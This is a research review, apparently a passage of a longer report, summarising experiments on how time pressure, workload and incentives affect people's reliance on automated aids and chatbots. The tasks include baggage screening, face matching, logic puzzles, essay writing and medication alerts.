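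The conflict makes sense given how well people could do the task alone. Averaged over both deadlines, Rieger and colleagues' participants were right 88.3% of the time without the aid and 86.3% with it. If the deadline lowered accuracy equally with and without the aid, unaided accuracy at five seconds was about 85%. That equals the aid's accuracy, so even the hurried group would not have done better by following it more often. Rieger and colleagues add that the earlier studies used much harsher deadlines, which may have forced people to depend on the aid. People with no time to inspect an image can only guess or follow the aid, but five seconds still lets them look for the knife. Tunstall and Rice's result fits this explanation, since a hurried person can still find easy targets alone.

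The luggage experiment also recorded how much people checked. After a glimpse of the whole image, participants could see only about 6% of it at a time, through a small window that they moved with the mouse. With a five-second limit, they moved the window faster, uncovering 14.7% of the image per second, compared with 11.3% under the longer limit. The shorter limit also made them search less of the image when the bag contained no weapon, but it didn't change how much they searched when there was one. Having the aid also made them stop sooner on bags without a weapon.

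This design comes close to testing rational inattention theory, which predicts that hurried people may investigate more with advice than without it if they would otherwise have guessed. The luggage screeners searched harmless bags less with the aid, and the deadline did not significantly change that. But at five seconds they were right far too often to have been guessing, so the theory doesn't predict that the aid would make them search more. Testing it would require a deadline short enough to make people without the aid give up on searching.

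Some of the harm from the deadline may have come from time running out before participants finished searching. They knew that a bag would count as declared safe if they didn't answer in time. The shorter limit increased missed weapons by 9.4 percentage points and false alarms by only 4.0. Unfinished searches would sometimes produce this pattern, but so would hurried searches that overlooked weapons.

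The aid in *Visual search behavior* was no better than the people using it, but Rieger and Manzey (2024) used a highly reliable one in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*. Participants searched a simulated medical image for letters. They again searched less under time pressure and when they had the aid, but time pressure made detection worse only for those working alone. Even so, people with the aid did worse than the aid did by itself.

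The timing of the advice may matter too. The same laboratory ran two more luggage experiments, in which people had 4.5 or 9 seconds per X-ray. The shorter limit reduced performance with or without an aid when the advice came before people inspected the image, but only without an aid when the advice came afterwards. It did not improve overall performance in either experiment.

### Faces that disappear

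More recently, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 online participants whether pairs of photographs showed the same person (*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*). Each pair disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants then answered, saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system, and answered again without the photographs. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. Seeing its verdict improved their accuracy in every condition, especially under greater time pressure.

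The deadline left participants with less information for their own judgment. It cannot have worked by reducing how much they checked the verdict against the faces, because they had no chance to do so. Without time pressure, people usually take five or six seconds to judge such pairs, and earlier studies consistently found lower accuracy with less time. Relying more on a 92.3% accurate system is a sensible response to a poor view of the faces. Even with its help, participants were less accurate on average than the system alone.

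When the system was wrong, they also did worse with its help than without it. It is harder to tell how much viewing time affected this, because each participant saw only two wrong verdicts at each speed. In an earlier version with easier faces, Hua and colleagues found the same pattern but no significant effect, possibly because people were already so accurate alone. That would fit the luggage experiment, where people also had little need of the aid.

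Hurried people can reject a lot of bad advice when the evidence is in front of them and easy to read. In the first experiment of *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025), 46 online participants saw X-rays of limbs with advice, supposedly from an AI system or from other people, about whether a bone was broken. After an unpredictable delay, a message urged them to respond faster. They agreed with 82% of the correct advice and 26% of the incorrect advice. Overall, they were right about 79% of the time, while the advice was right about 65% of the time. The fractures were among the easiest in the collection to see. The researchers also did not vary the time pressure, so the result doesn't show how much better people would have done without it.

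### Staying with the first answer

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested whether more time helps people move away from an AI system's answer. They suspected anchoring, in which people start from a number or answer they have seen and adjust too little. Some researchers regard stopping this adjustment early as a rational way to save time.

In Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass a class, using ten facts about each student and a prediction from a simple statistical model. The workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and could not move on early. The researchers described the model as 85% accurate, but only 58.3% of the predictions in the test were right, partly because the researchers had reversed eight correct ones to create errors that people could recognise.

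Participants disagreed with 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. Each figure comes from only 94 decisions, two per participant. The estimated increase was about one percentage point per second, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 1.8. Disagreement with the other predictions stayed near 10% at every deadline, although a quarter of these were wrong too. Extra time apparently helped when people knew enough to recognise an error.

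The experiment had no group that worked without AI under the same deadlines, so it can't separate anchoring from a lack of time to read ten facts. Someone who has read only four of them may be right to defer to a model that is supposedly 85% accurate.

A second experiment with 479 people gave stronger evidence of anchoring and weaker evidence that time reduces it. The AI model had access to only seven of the ten facts. The table shows how often people were right when the model was wrong and had low confidence in its prediction.

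| | Time per student | Correct when the model was wrong and unsure |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| AI | 17.5 seconds | 36.4% |
| AI, with more time when the model was unsure | 25 seconds | 37.5% |
| The same, with the model's confidence shown | 25 seconds | 43.8% |

When people had the same 25 seconds, seeing the wrong prediction reduced accuracy by 24 points. Having 25 seconds instead of 17.5 was associated with an improvement of only about one point, compared with the seven or eight expected from the first experiment. The errors differed between the two experiments, which may explain some of this gap. Across all 40 students, every group scored between 61% and 62%, because the AI's help when it was right offset the harm when it was wrong.

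The confidence-based schedule gave people only ten seconds when the model was confident, which should have made them agree with it more often. But they agreed 84% of the time, compared with about 88% in the groups that had 17.5 seconds on average. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that getting extra time only for the model's weakest predictions made people distrust it.

Shorter deadlines can also reduce acceptance directly. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separated the time for forming a first answer from the time for weighing the AI's suggestion. Participants worked on spatial reasoning and estimating counts. They were more likely to follow the suggestion when they had longer to consider it. The effect of the time for the first answer depended on the task.

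*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which concerns emergency clinicians, reconciles these findings by suggesting that hurried people stay with whichever answer came first. Rastogi and colleagues showed participants the AI's answer at the start, so a short deadline kept them close to it. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, people had already committed to their own answer, and the deadline kept them close to that. Because changing one's mind takes time, the same deadline could increase overreliance or underreliance, depending on when the advice appears.

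This account does not explain every result. The face-matching participants also answered first, but the advice helped them most when they had the least time. Their deadline limited how long they saw the faces, which weakened their first answer, whereas limiting the time to reconsider makes that answer harder to abandon. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), the average weight of advice also rose under time pressure, from 0.48 to 0.54.

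Another possibility is that a deadline changes which answer people lean toward before they look at the evidence. In the master's thesis *Under Pressure* (van Rossum, 2025), 74 people judged patterns that resembled QR codes, with advice that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Van Rossum fitted a model in which a person starts somewhere between two answers and moves toward one as evidence comes in. The advice mostly changed the starting point. With enough time, people started out leaning against AI advice that was 60% accurate, which was a mistake because such advice is still better than chance. Time pressure reduced this aversion but did not make people rely more on AI advice that was 80% accurate. It increased agreement with human advice only when that advice was highly accurate.

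### Logic puzzles with and without a timer

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) compared people with and without AI under the same time pressure, which can show whether greater reliance was a mistake. Online participants prescribed medicines to sick aliens, using a list of each alien's symptoms and a set of treatment rules. The best medicine earned a score of 1, a valid but inferior one earned 0.5, and a wrong one earned 0. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time and each of the other two kinds 20% of the time, for an average score of 0.70.

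In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Those under time pressure saw a countdown for the whole session and a 60-second countdown for each puzzle. The puzzle countdown turned red at zero, but they could still answer. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation immediately, while others had to give their own answer first. The last two columns show how often people agreed with a wrong or inferior recommendation, which Swaroop and colleagues counted as overreliance.

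| | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer | Overreliance, no timer | Overreliance, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| AI first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

The timer reduced the unaided score by 15 points but the aided scores by only 3. A hurried person could expect to score 0.51 working alone and 0.70 by accepting every recommendation, so relying more on the AI was the right response to the timer. People who saw the recommendation first scored 0.74, better than either, even though they accepted 59% of the bad recommendations, which would look like poor use of the AI if judged only by overreliance.

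Without a timer, the ways of showing AI advice did not differ significantly in accuracy, speed or overreliance. With a timer, showing the recommendation first was faster than asking for the person's own answer first, and about as accurate. In 20 minutes, a hurried person would complete about 29 puzzles and earn about 22 points if they saw the recommendation first, compared with about 22 puzzles and 17 points if they gave their own answer first. Showing the recommendation first seems better, then, for a long queue of minor cases. But hurried people who saw the recommendation first lost about twice as many points to mistakes over the session as people who saw it first without a timer (roughly 8 against 4). Those mistakes would matter more if a wrong medicine could kill a patient.

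People may still have been checking the AI's recommendations even as overreliance rose from 41% to 59%. Half of the recommendations that could count as overreliance if accepted were for valid but inferior medicines. The AI's explanation was easy to verify, so a participant could confirm that a medicine was valid and accept it without looking for a better one. This is satisficing in Simon's sense, and it counts as overreliance even though the participant checked. Swaroop and colleagues did not record which rules people read, so the experiment can't show how often this happened.

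In an earlier experiment, 159 people worked with the timer switching on or off every five minutes. Among those who saw the recommendation first, overreliance was 51% without the timer and 56% with it, which was not a significant difference. People who had worked with the timer kept working quickly after it disappeared. If this also happens at work, people may keep working quickly through a quiet afternoon after a busy morning.

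People also differed consistently in how much they overrelied on the AI. In the main experiment, Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into two equal groups by overreliance, and found that behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted behaviour in the second ten. The group with lower overreliance scored higher than both the AI and people without AI, while the other group did not reliably beat the AI. Some of the difference between the groups is to be expected, because agreeing with bad recommendations lowers the score.

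An exploratory analysis suggested that the groups need different help. On hard puzzles with a timer, people who overrelied more scored 55% when they saw the recommendation first and 70% when they had to answer first. The others were about equally accurate either way, and were faster when they saw the recommendation first. Personality questionnaires predicted overreliance only marginally, so a system would have to learn which group someone belonged to by observing their answers. Participants in these comparisons received a random mixture of arrangements, and Swaroop and colleagues did not test a system that adapted to each person.

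### Military decisions in four seconds

Researchers have used military tasks to measure both how well people detect AI errors and how responsible they feel. In Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants assigned uninhabited vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice. They detected fewer of the aid's errors with 12 seconds per decision than with 25, according to the summary in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025).

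In Salatino and colleagues' own experiment, 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels decided whether to launch drone attacks on groups of enemies, with 4 or 15 seconds per decision. In some scenarios, an attack was clearly justified or clearly wrong. In others, it could harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding back could endanger allied troops. In half of the conditions, participants saw an AI recommendation after reviewing the scenario and before deciding.

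Salatino and colleagues expected the shorter deadline to increase overreliance, but they did not report how often the AI was right or how often people agreed with it. The only effect on decisions they report is that of the scenario. Participants attacked in 96% of the cases where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of those where it was clearly wrong, and 60% of the dilemmas.

Participants did feel slightly less responsible under the shorter deadline. On a scale from −100 to 100, average responsibility was 73.3 with 15 seconds and 70.8 with 4. AI support had a larger effect, lowering the average from 75.2 to 69.1. Salatino and colleagues see the deadline's effect as support for the idea that time pressure may lead to overreliance. However, the averages for the two deadlines include decisions made without AI, and people may feel less responsible for any choice they had little time to consider.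 The experiment does not show whether the deadline reduced checking or made unaided decisions worse. The deadline may also have cut off some of the most difficult decisions, because the next scenario began automatically if a participant had not answered in time.

### What laboratory deadlines leave out

Most of these participants had little to lose. Rastogi and colleagues' workers could earn a $1 bonus for accuracy, and their predictions had no effect on whether anyone failed a class. Swaroop and colleagues offered $3 to the best performer in each condition. People might check more when a patient or client could suffer, or they might panic and check less. Raising the pay in these experiments would not settle which is more likely, because a professional also has to answer to colleagues and may face the same client again.

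The tasks also make checking unusually easy. In the alien puzzles, all the evidence was on the screen, and participants needed no prior knowledge. Swaroop and colleagues note that new puzzles may keep people thinking carefully throughout, whereas routine work may not. A tenants' adviser has to know where to find the statute and how to interpret it, and may find that checking one answer raises more questions. The face-matching experiment is closer to the adviser's situation in that the evidence is out of sight when the answer arrives, but its participants could not look at the evidence again, whereas the adviser could open the statute.

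In nearly all of these experiments, the recommendation appeared automatically. At work, people often decide whether to ask AI at all, and a deadline can affect that decision too. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 2009), people planning military strikes could call on automation for help. Under time pressure, they used it more often, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly. An experiment that always shows a recommendation cannot measure this increase in requests.

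The older results are also a poor guide to how many errors people would accept from a current AI system. Rastogi and colleagues' model made predictions from at most ten facts, and the alien puzzles used a scripted error rate. Newer systems can give long, persuasive arguments for an answer, which may take longer to check than a one-word recommendation. The experiments from 2025 and 2026 cover other tasks, but several still use simulated advice with errors that the researchers chose.

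Letting people take as long as they like is more natural than setting a deadline, but the results are harder to interpret. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated longer rejected more of the AI's advice, both incorrect and correct. They may have found reasons to disagree during the extra time, or they may have taken longer because they already doubted the answer.

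## Deadlines and reasoning or writing with a chatbot

Typing a question to a chatbot and reading the reply takes time, so people working under a deadline have less time to solve the problem themselves. Two studies from 2026 examined how deadlines affect chatbot use. In one, people solved short reasoning problems with a chatbot that was secretly wrong about half the time. In the other, people wrote an essay from a set of documents and had access to a chatbot at different stages.

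### Tri-System Theory and cognitive surrender

In the preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) add a third system to the fast thinking (System 1) and slow thinking (System 2) of dual-process theories. Their Tri-System Theory defines System 3 as reasoning that an AI system does outside the brain. People can use System 3 in two main ways. In cognitive offloading, they hand over part of a task but keep thinking about it, as with a calculator. In cognitive surrender, they adopt the AI's answer as their own without verifying it. Shaw and Nave expect surrender to be more common when people are short of time, know little about the subject or trust AI a lot. They accept that surrender can be sensible when the AI is more accurate than the person.

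Offloading and surrender differ in what a person thinks before answering, but the experiments recorded only whether people opened the chat and what they answered. When the chatbot was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted people who followed it as surrendering, and people who rejected it and then found the right answer as offloading. Someone who followed a wrong answer after reading the chatbot's explanation carefully and finding it convincing was therefore counted as surrendering.

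### A chatbot that is right half the time

All three experiments used seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question suggests an obvious wrong answer. For example, a pot and its lid cost $22 together, and the pot costs $20 more than the lid. How much is the lid? Many people think of $2, but then the pot would cost $20, which is only $18 more. The correct answer is $1. Checking an answer like this takes a few seconds and no special knowledge. Shaw says in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026) that a little verification was enough to find out whether the chatbot was right.

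In Study 1, 121 people worked alone in a university laboratory and another 238 could open a chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the model randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Those with access opened the chat on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones.

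People working alone solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Both chatbot figures include problems on which people never opened the chat.

The 79.8% overstates how many errors the chatbot caused, because its wrong answers were ones people tend to think of themselves. Access to a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 points over all problems, but people asked it about only 52.8% of them. If access made no difference to the other problems, accuracy fell by about 27 points (14.3/0.528) on the problems where they asked. On that assumption, for every 100 times people consulted a wrong chatbot, they followed it about 80 times but would have been wrong about 53 times anyway. All 80 are overreliance under the traditional convention, but only about 27 are under the newer one, which includes only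 errors that advice causes.

By the same calculation, accuracy rose by about 46 points when people consulted a correct chatbot. Even a chatbot that was wrong half the time therefore raised average accuracy, from 45.8% to about 51%.

The chatbot raised confidence by more than that. Participants with the chatbot were 77.0% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65.3% for those without it. Their confidence did not fall significantly when more of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In Study 3, participants rated their confidence after every problem, and their ratings did not differ significantly between problems where the chatbot was right and those where it was wrong. Participants' confidence would therefore have been a poor guide to which answers needed checking.

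### Thirty seconds per problem

Study 2 had 485 participants, some in the laboratory and some online. Of these, 228 had 30 seconds for each problem, and the others had no time limit. Everyone had the chatbot for six of the seven problems and worked alone on the other, which came at a random point. Answers not given in time counted as wrong.

Shaw and Nave called people who opened the chat at least twice AI-Users and the others Independents.

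| | No limit | 30 seconds | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% | −12.9 |
| Followed the chatbot when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% | −2.3 |
| Correct, working alone | 46.9% | 32.6% | −14.3 |
| Correct, with chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% | −13.0 |
| Correct, Independents | 51.5% | 34.0% | −17.5 |
| Correct, AI-Users, chatbot right | 80.0% | 71.3% | −8.7 |
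| Correct, AI-Users, chatbot wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% | −8.3 |

Participants in Shaw and Nave's study opened the chat on 49.9% of problems under the 30-second deadline and 53.9% without it, although Shaw and Nave had expected time pressure to make people rely more on the chatbot. By contrast, the military planners in Boussemart and colleagues' experiment used automation more often when hurried. Thirty seconds may be too short for a chatbot to be an attractive shortcut, since typing the question and reading the reply could take most of that time.

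With the deadline, people followed right answers less often but wrong answers about as often as before. The difference between these two changes was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that hurried people became worse at telling good advice from bad. Some people may also have had the right answer in the chat window when time ran out.

Shaw and Nave's pooled analysis of all three experiments suggests a different problem: the deadline made it harder to correct a wrong answer after rejecting it. When the chatbot was wrong, people who consulted it under the deadline rejected its answer and found the right one 6.2% of the time, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly 13.8% of the time. Without the deadline, the figures were roughly 18% and 6%. The deadline therefore had little effect on how often people rejected a wrong answer, but the share of those rejections that led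 to the right answer fell from about three quarters to less than a third. This is consistent with the delegation model, in which catching an error is of little use without the time to fix it.

These pooled figures imply that hurried people followed wrong advice 80% of the time, but the table gives 72.3%, possibly because it counts a timeout as not following the advice, while the pooled analysis leaves timeouts out. If so, about one consultation in ten timed out, and the hurried people who did answer followed wrong advice somewhat more often than people without a deadline (80% against 74.6%).

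### Whether AI buffers time pressure

Shaw and Nave conclude that accurate AI buffers the effects of time pressure. In the table, Independents lost 17.5 points under the deadline, while AI-Users lost only 8.7 when the chatbot was right. But AI-Users lost about as little when the chatbot was wrong, and its accuracy can't explain that smaller loss. However, their score in that condition started at 20.4%, so it could not fall as far.

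Participants also chose their own group by deciding whether to open the chat. AI-Users trusted AI more than Independents did, and the groups may have differed in other ways that affected how well they coped with the deadline. The deadline could also have changed who was in each group, for instance if slow typists gave up on the chat when they had only 30 seconds.

The pooled data avoid this problem because they include everyone, and the chatbot was right or wrong at random. Under the deadline, accuracy fell by 13.5 points when people worked alone, by the same amount when the chatbot was set to be right, and by 11.3 points when it was set to be wrong. People consulted the chatbot on about half of the problems, so if a correct chatbot had fully protected them from the deadline, the loss should have been only about half as large as when they worked alone.

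AI-Users with a correct chatbot and a 30-second limit solved 71.3% of the problems, far more than the 46.9% that people solved alone with no time limit. This is a large benefit, but it does not mean that the deadline reduced AI-Users' performance less.

Whether these people relied on the chatbot too much depends on how well they could do without it. If they had asked it every time and accepted every answer, they would have scored about 50%, as long as nobody ran out of time. Hurried people scored 32.6% alone and 38.9% with the chatbot available, so on average they would have done better by relying on it more. People without a deadline scored 51.9% with the chatbot available, so accepting every answer would not have helped them.

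### Pay and feedback

In Study 3, 238 of 450 online participants earned $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. Those who opened the chat rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for people without pay or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were more selective and not just more suspicious.

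| | Working alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

With pay and feedback, people did so much better alone that a chatbot with 50% accuracy did not help them. They solved 63.3% of the problems with it and 64.2% without it. They still followed more than half of its wrong answers, which is a clearer mistake than under the deadline, when their own accuracy was only 32.6%.

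Participants could see from the feedback when they had got a problem wrong, but they had few chances to learn from it. The chatbot was available for only six problems and was wrong on about three of them, and participants did not always consult it. Their continued use of wrong answers does not show that they would have kept following such a chatbot for weeks.

Because participants got both pay and feedback, the experiment can't show which one made the difference. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied feedback separately. Participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a chatbot that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. People who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to accept the always-right chatbot's position 67% of the time and the always-wrong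 one's 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two chatbots were equally persuasive. Feedback could therefore account for much of the improvement in Study 3. Pay probably contributed too, since in another set of experiments it made people ask for AI advice less often.

Those experiments also let people decline to answer. Shaw and Nave did not measure how often people do this. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose a model that got nearly all of these questions wrong. People without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions in one experiment and 44% in its replication. When people could ask the model, they declined only 6% and 3%. The caseworker who offers to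 call back is also withholding an answer, and these results suggest that people do this much less once a chatbot has given them something to say.

Marcoccia and colleagues note that following AI advice is usually rational, so it is hard to interpret as a failure. They argue that sensible delegation can't explain their own results because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Some stronger models the researchers tried often answered correctly, except on the hardest question. Someone used to such models had reason to expect a correct answer from this one too.

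### Who follows wrong answers

Shaw and Nave gave participants a two-minute test of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and measured their need for cognition (how much they enjoy effortful thinking). In Study 1, participants with higher fluid intelligence followed fewer of the chatbot's wrong answers. Those with a higher need for cognition opened the chat less often and did better when the chatbot was wrong, but once they had asked it, they were not reliably less likely to follow it.

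In Study 2, neither trait reliably predicted how much people used the chat or whether they followed its answers. The two studies' results for fluid intelligence conflict less than they seem to, because Study 1 looked specifically at wrong advice, while Study 2's analysis combined right and wrong advice. Someone who followed more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones could still follow an average share overall. In the pooled data, people who scored higher on either trait showed a smaller difference in accuracy between when they got right advice and when they got wrong advice, and this association was somewhat stronger for fluid intelligence.

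In one comparison in Study 2, AI-Users did have a lower need for cognition than Independents (3.36 against 3.57). However, the statistical test appears to treat several answers from the same person as coming from different people, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. The evidence for trust is more consistent, since people who trusted AI more used the chatbot more and followed it more often in both studies.

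### Essays in ten or thirty minutes

Reasoning problems have one right answer, which a person can find or accept in seconds. Much chatbot use involves longer reading and writing tasks, where the order of the work may matter as well as the time available. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 online participants to imagine they were on a city council. A company had contaminated the water and offered to deal with the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents, including a leaked cost estimate, a campaign pamphlet and an interview with the company's founder, and wrote an essay explaining whether they would accept the offer.

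Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. In a pilot without a time limit, people took 20 minutes on average. Some participants could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o throughout, some only in the first third of the time, some only in the last third and some not at all. The chatbot had all seven documents loaded and linked its replies to them.

Essays earned a point for each valid argument, reference to a document or judgment of a source's trustworthiness, and lost a point for each fabrication, writing error or repeated argument. A language model graded the essays, and one of the researchers scored 100 participants' essays by hand to check its grading. The two sets of grades matched about 95% of the time on whether a given argument was present. After the essay, participants summarised as many documents as they could from memory, for up to seven points.

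| | Early access | Continuous access | Late access | No access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay score, 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| Essay score, 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |
| Recall, 10 minutes | 1.96 | 1.85 | 1.94 | 2.11 |
| Recall, 30 minutes | 2.23 | 2.03 | 2.56 | 2.99 |

People who had the chatbot from the start wrote the best essays on average when they had 10 minutes, and the worst when they had 30. The interaction between time and access was statistically strong, but the differences between individual groups were less clear. At 10 minutes, people with early or continuous access scored significantly higher than those with late access, but not significantly higher than those with no access. The late-access group had the chatbot for only about the last three minutes, and may have done badly because it arrived while they were trying to finish. At 30 minutes, no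 two groups' scores differed significantly. The experiment therefore shows that the effect of access depends on the time available, but it is less certain that early access is better than none under a tight deadline, or worse than none when there is more time.

The reversal occurs mainly because people who started without the chatbot gained more from the extra 20 minutes. Those who never had it improved by 3.0 points and those with late access by 3.9, but those with early access improved by only 0.7 and those with continuous access by 1.2. Reading seven documents and writing an essay in 10 minutes is hard, so a quick summary saves a lot of work. In 30 minutes, people can read the documents themselves and return to them for more arguments. When given 30 minutes, participants without the chatbot opened 3.6 different documents while writing, compared with 2.4 for those with continuous access.

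Zhi and colleagues also counted arguments that did not appear in the chatbot's replies. People with late or no access included about two more of these in their essays when they had the longer time than when they had the shorter time, while people with early or continuous access included hardly any more. Over 30 minutes, the chatbot gave people with continuous access 6.7 valid arguments on average, but their essays contained only 4.4 in total.

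Zhi and colleagues suggest that early replies anchored people to their initial thoughts. Satisficing would also explain the results, because someone who quickly produces a decent essay has little reason to keep looking for arguments. Participants earned a flat fee, so a better essay earned them nothing extra. The time limits were also fixed, so the experiment couldn't measure any time the chatbot might have saved. If an office worker could write a 4.7-point essay in 12 minutes with AI and a 5.8-point essay in 30 minutes without it, the quicker option might be better for a routine memo. Testing that would require letting people stop when they were satisfied.

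People who finish with less reading may also remember less. After 30 minutes, people with continuous access remembered significantly less than people without the chatbot (2.03 against 2.99), and the difference was similar but less certain for people with early access. After 10 minutes, all groups remembered about equally little. A council member who has to defend the decision at a meeting may need to remember the documents, even if the essay is good enough.

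In the 30-minute condition, people with late access to the chatbot gave about as many arguments as those without it, but their essays were less one-sided, an advantage the essay score does not measure. Some had argued only against the offer before the chatbot became available, then asked it about both sides and added points in favour. They were using AI to check their own reasoning, the reverse of checking an AI answer.

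Zhi and colleagues' results are weak evidence of whether people checked the chatbot. In tests and pilots, the researchers found no case in which it misrepresented a document, so even a careful check would probably have found nothing wrong. A person who opened a document while writing might also have been looking for another argument rather than verifying a summary. Among participants who had 30 minutes and early or continuous access to the chatbot, the most commonly reported approach was "verification and clarification". But this meant using the chatbot to confirm facts and clear up uncertainties, so a participant could report verifying something without looking at the original document.

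The study's closest measure of checking was how well participants judged the sources. Given 30 minutes, those with continuous access to the chatbot correctly rated the trustworthiness of 34% of the documents, compared with 44% for those without it. Participants with access may have paid less attention to who had written each document. The researchers could test whether they would also miss errors in the chatbot's summaries by planting some, as Shaw and Nave did with their answers, and recording whether people opened the relevant document before using the false claim.

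## Mental effort, workload and stakes

In the city council experiment, people with 30 minutes and a chatbot opened fewer documents than people without a chatbot, so a shortage of time is not the only reason for checking less. Checking also takes mental effort. A caseworker may be typing up the last call while reading the chatbot's answer, the statute may be badly drafted, or the caseworker may be poor at reading statutes or dislike it. Studies often describe all of these as "workload" or "cognitive load", but they need different remedies, because taking away the typing doesn't make the statute any clearer.

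### Watching a machine while doing something else

In a classic 1993 study, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that operators monitored reliable automation less well when they had other tasks to do at the same time.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) summarises earlier reviews according to which automation bias occurs even when people have a single task. Many researchers concluded that it occurs only when people are multitasking, but according to these reviews it depends more on cognitive load, especially on how complex it is to verify that the automation is right. The paper also mentions the "cognitive miser" hypothesis, which holds that people tend to minimise mental effort.

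### Prescribing with faulty alerts

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, gave 120 Australian medical students one main task, which was to prescribe medicines for nine imaginary patients. Each patient's list contained one medicine that would be dangerous for them. In a third of the scenarios, the software raised an alert about the dangerous medicine. In another third, it missed the danger and raised a false alert about a safe medicine. In the rest, it gave no alerts. Students could look up any medicine in a built-in drug reference and were told to always double-check alerts there.

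Short scenarios had three medicines and long ones had eight, with more symptoms, test results and allergies to check them against. In some short scenarios, a dose calculation interrupted the students.

| | Missed the danger, no alerts | Missed the danger, correct alerts | Missed the danger, faulty alerts | Withheld a safe medicine, faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
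| Short, interrupted | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% | 59.5% |
| Long | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% | 64.2% |

Faulty alerts did a lot of harm even though the students had no second task while prescribing. Neither the interruption nor the longer list made this harm significantly worse.

These null results are weak evidence that load doesn't matter. Students without alerts missed about as many dangers in long scenarios as in short ones, so Lyell and colleagues suspect that the two kinds of scenario did not differ enough in difficulty. After an interruption, the half-finished prescription on the screen could remind students where they were. The interruption also came only once a student was looking at drug information, so it could disrupt a check but not discourage the student from starting one. A ringing phone might discourage the caseworker from starting a check.

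Whether the students relied too much on the alerts depends on how often they expected the alerts to be right. They made 0.56 errors per scenario without alerts, 0.14 with correct alerts and 1.42 with faulty ones, counting both missed dangers and withheld safe medicines. At those rates, alerts would reduce errors overall if they were right in more than about two thirds of scenarios. The researchers had described the alerts as "highly accurate" but occasionally incorrect, but they failed in half of the scenarios with alerts. Students who believed the description had good reason to use the alerts, though they also had a drug reference one click away and instructions to open it.

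*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) analysed software logs of when students opened the reference, leaving out the interrupted scenarios. When students opened it, they spent 34% of their time in it without alerts, 26.6% with faulty alerts and 18.2% with correct ones. Fewer students looked up the dangerous medicine when the alerts were faulty than when there were none, and those who didn't look it up were more likely to miss the danger. This is direct evidence that automated alerts reduced checking.

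Students also spent a smaller share of their time in the reference in long scenarios, which had eight medicines to check (19.5%), than in short ones, which had three (33.6%). Median completion times were 5 minutes 25 seconds and 2 minutes 45 seconds, so students spent roughly 63 seconds checking in long scenarios and 55 in short ones, or about 8 seconds per medicine instead of 18. They seem to have had a rough idea of how much checking was enough in total, and to have divided it among however many medicines there were. However, the proportion who opened the page for the dangerous medicine did not differ significantly between long and short scenarios, and neither did the number of dangers they missed.

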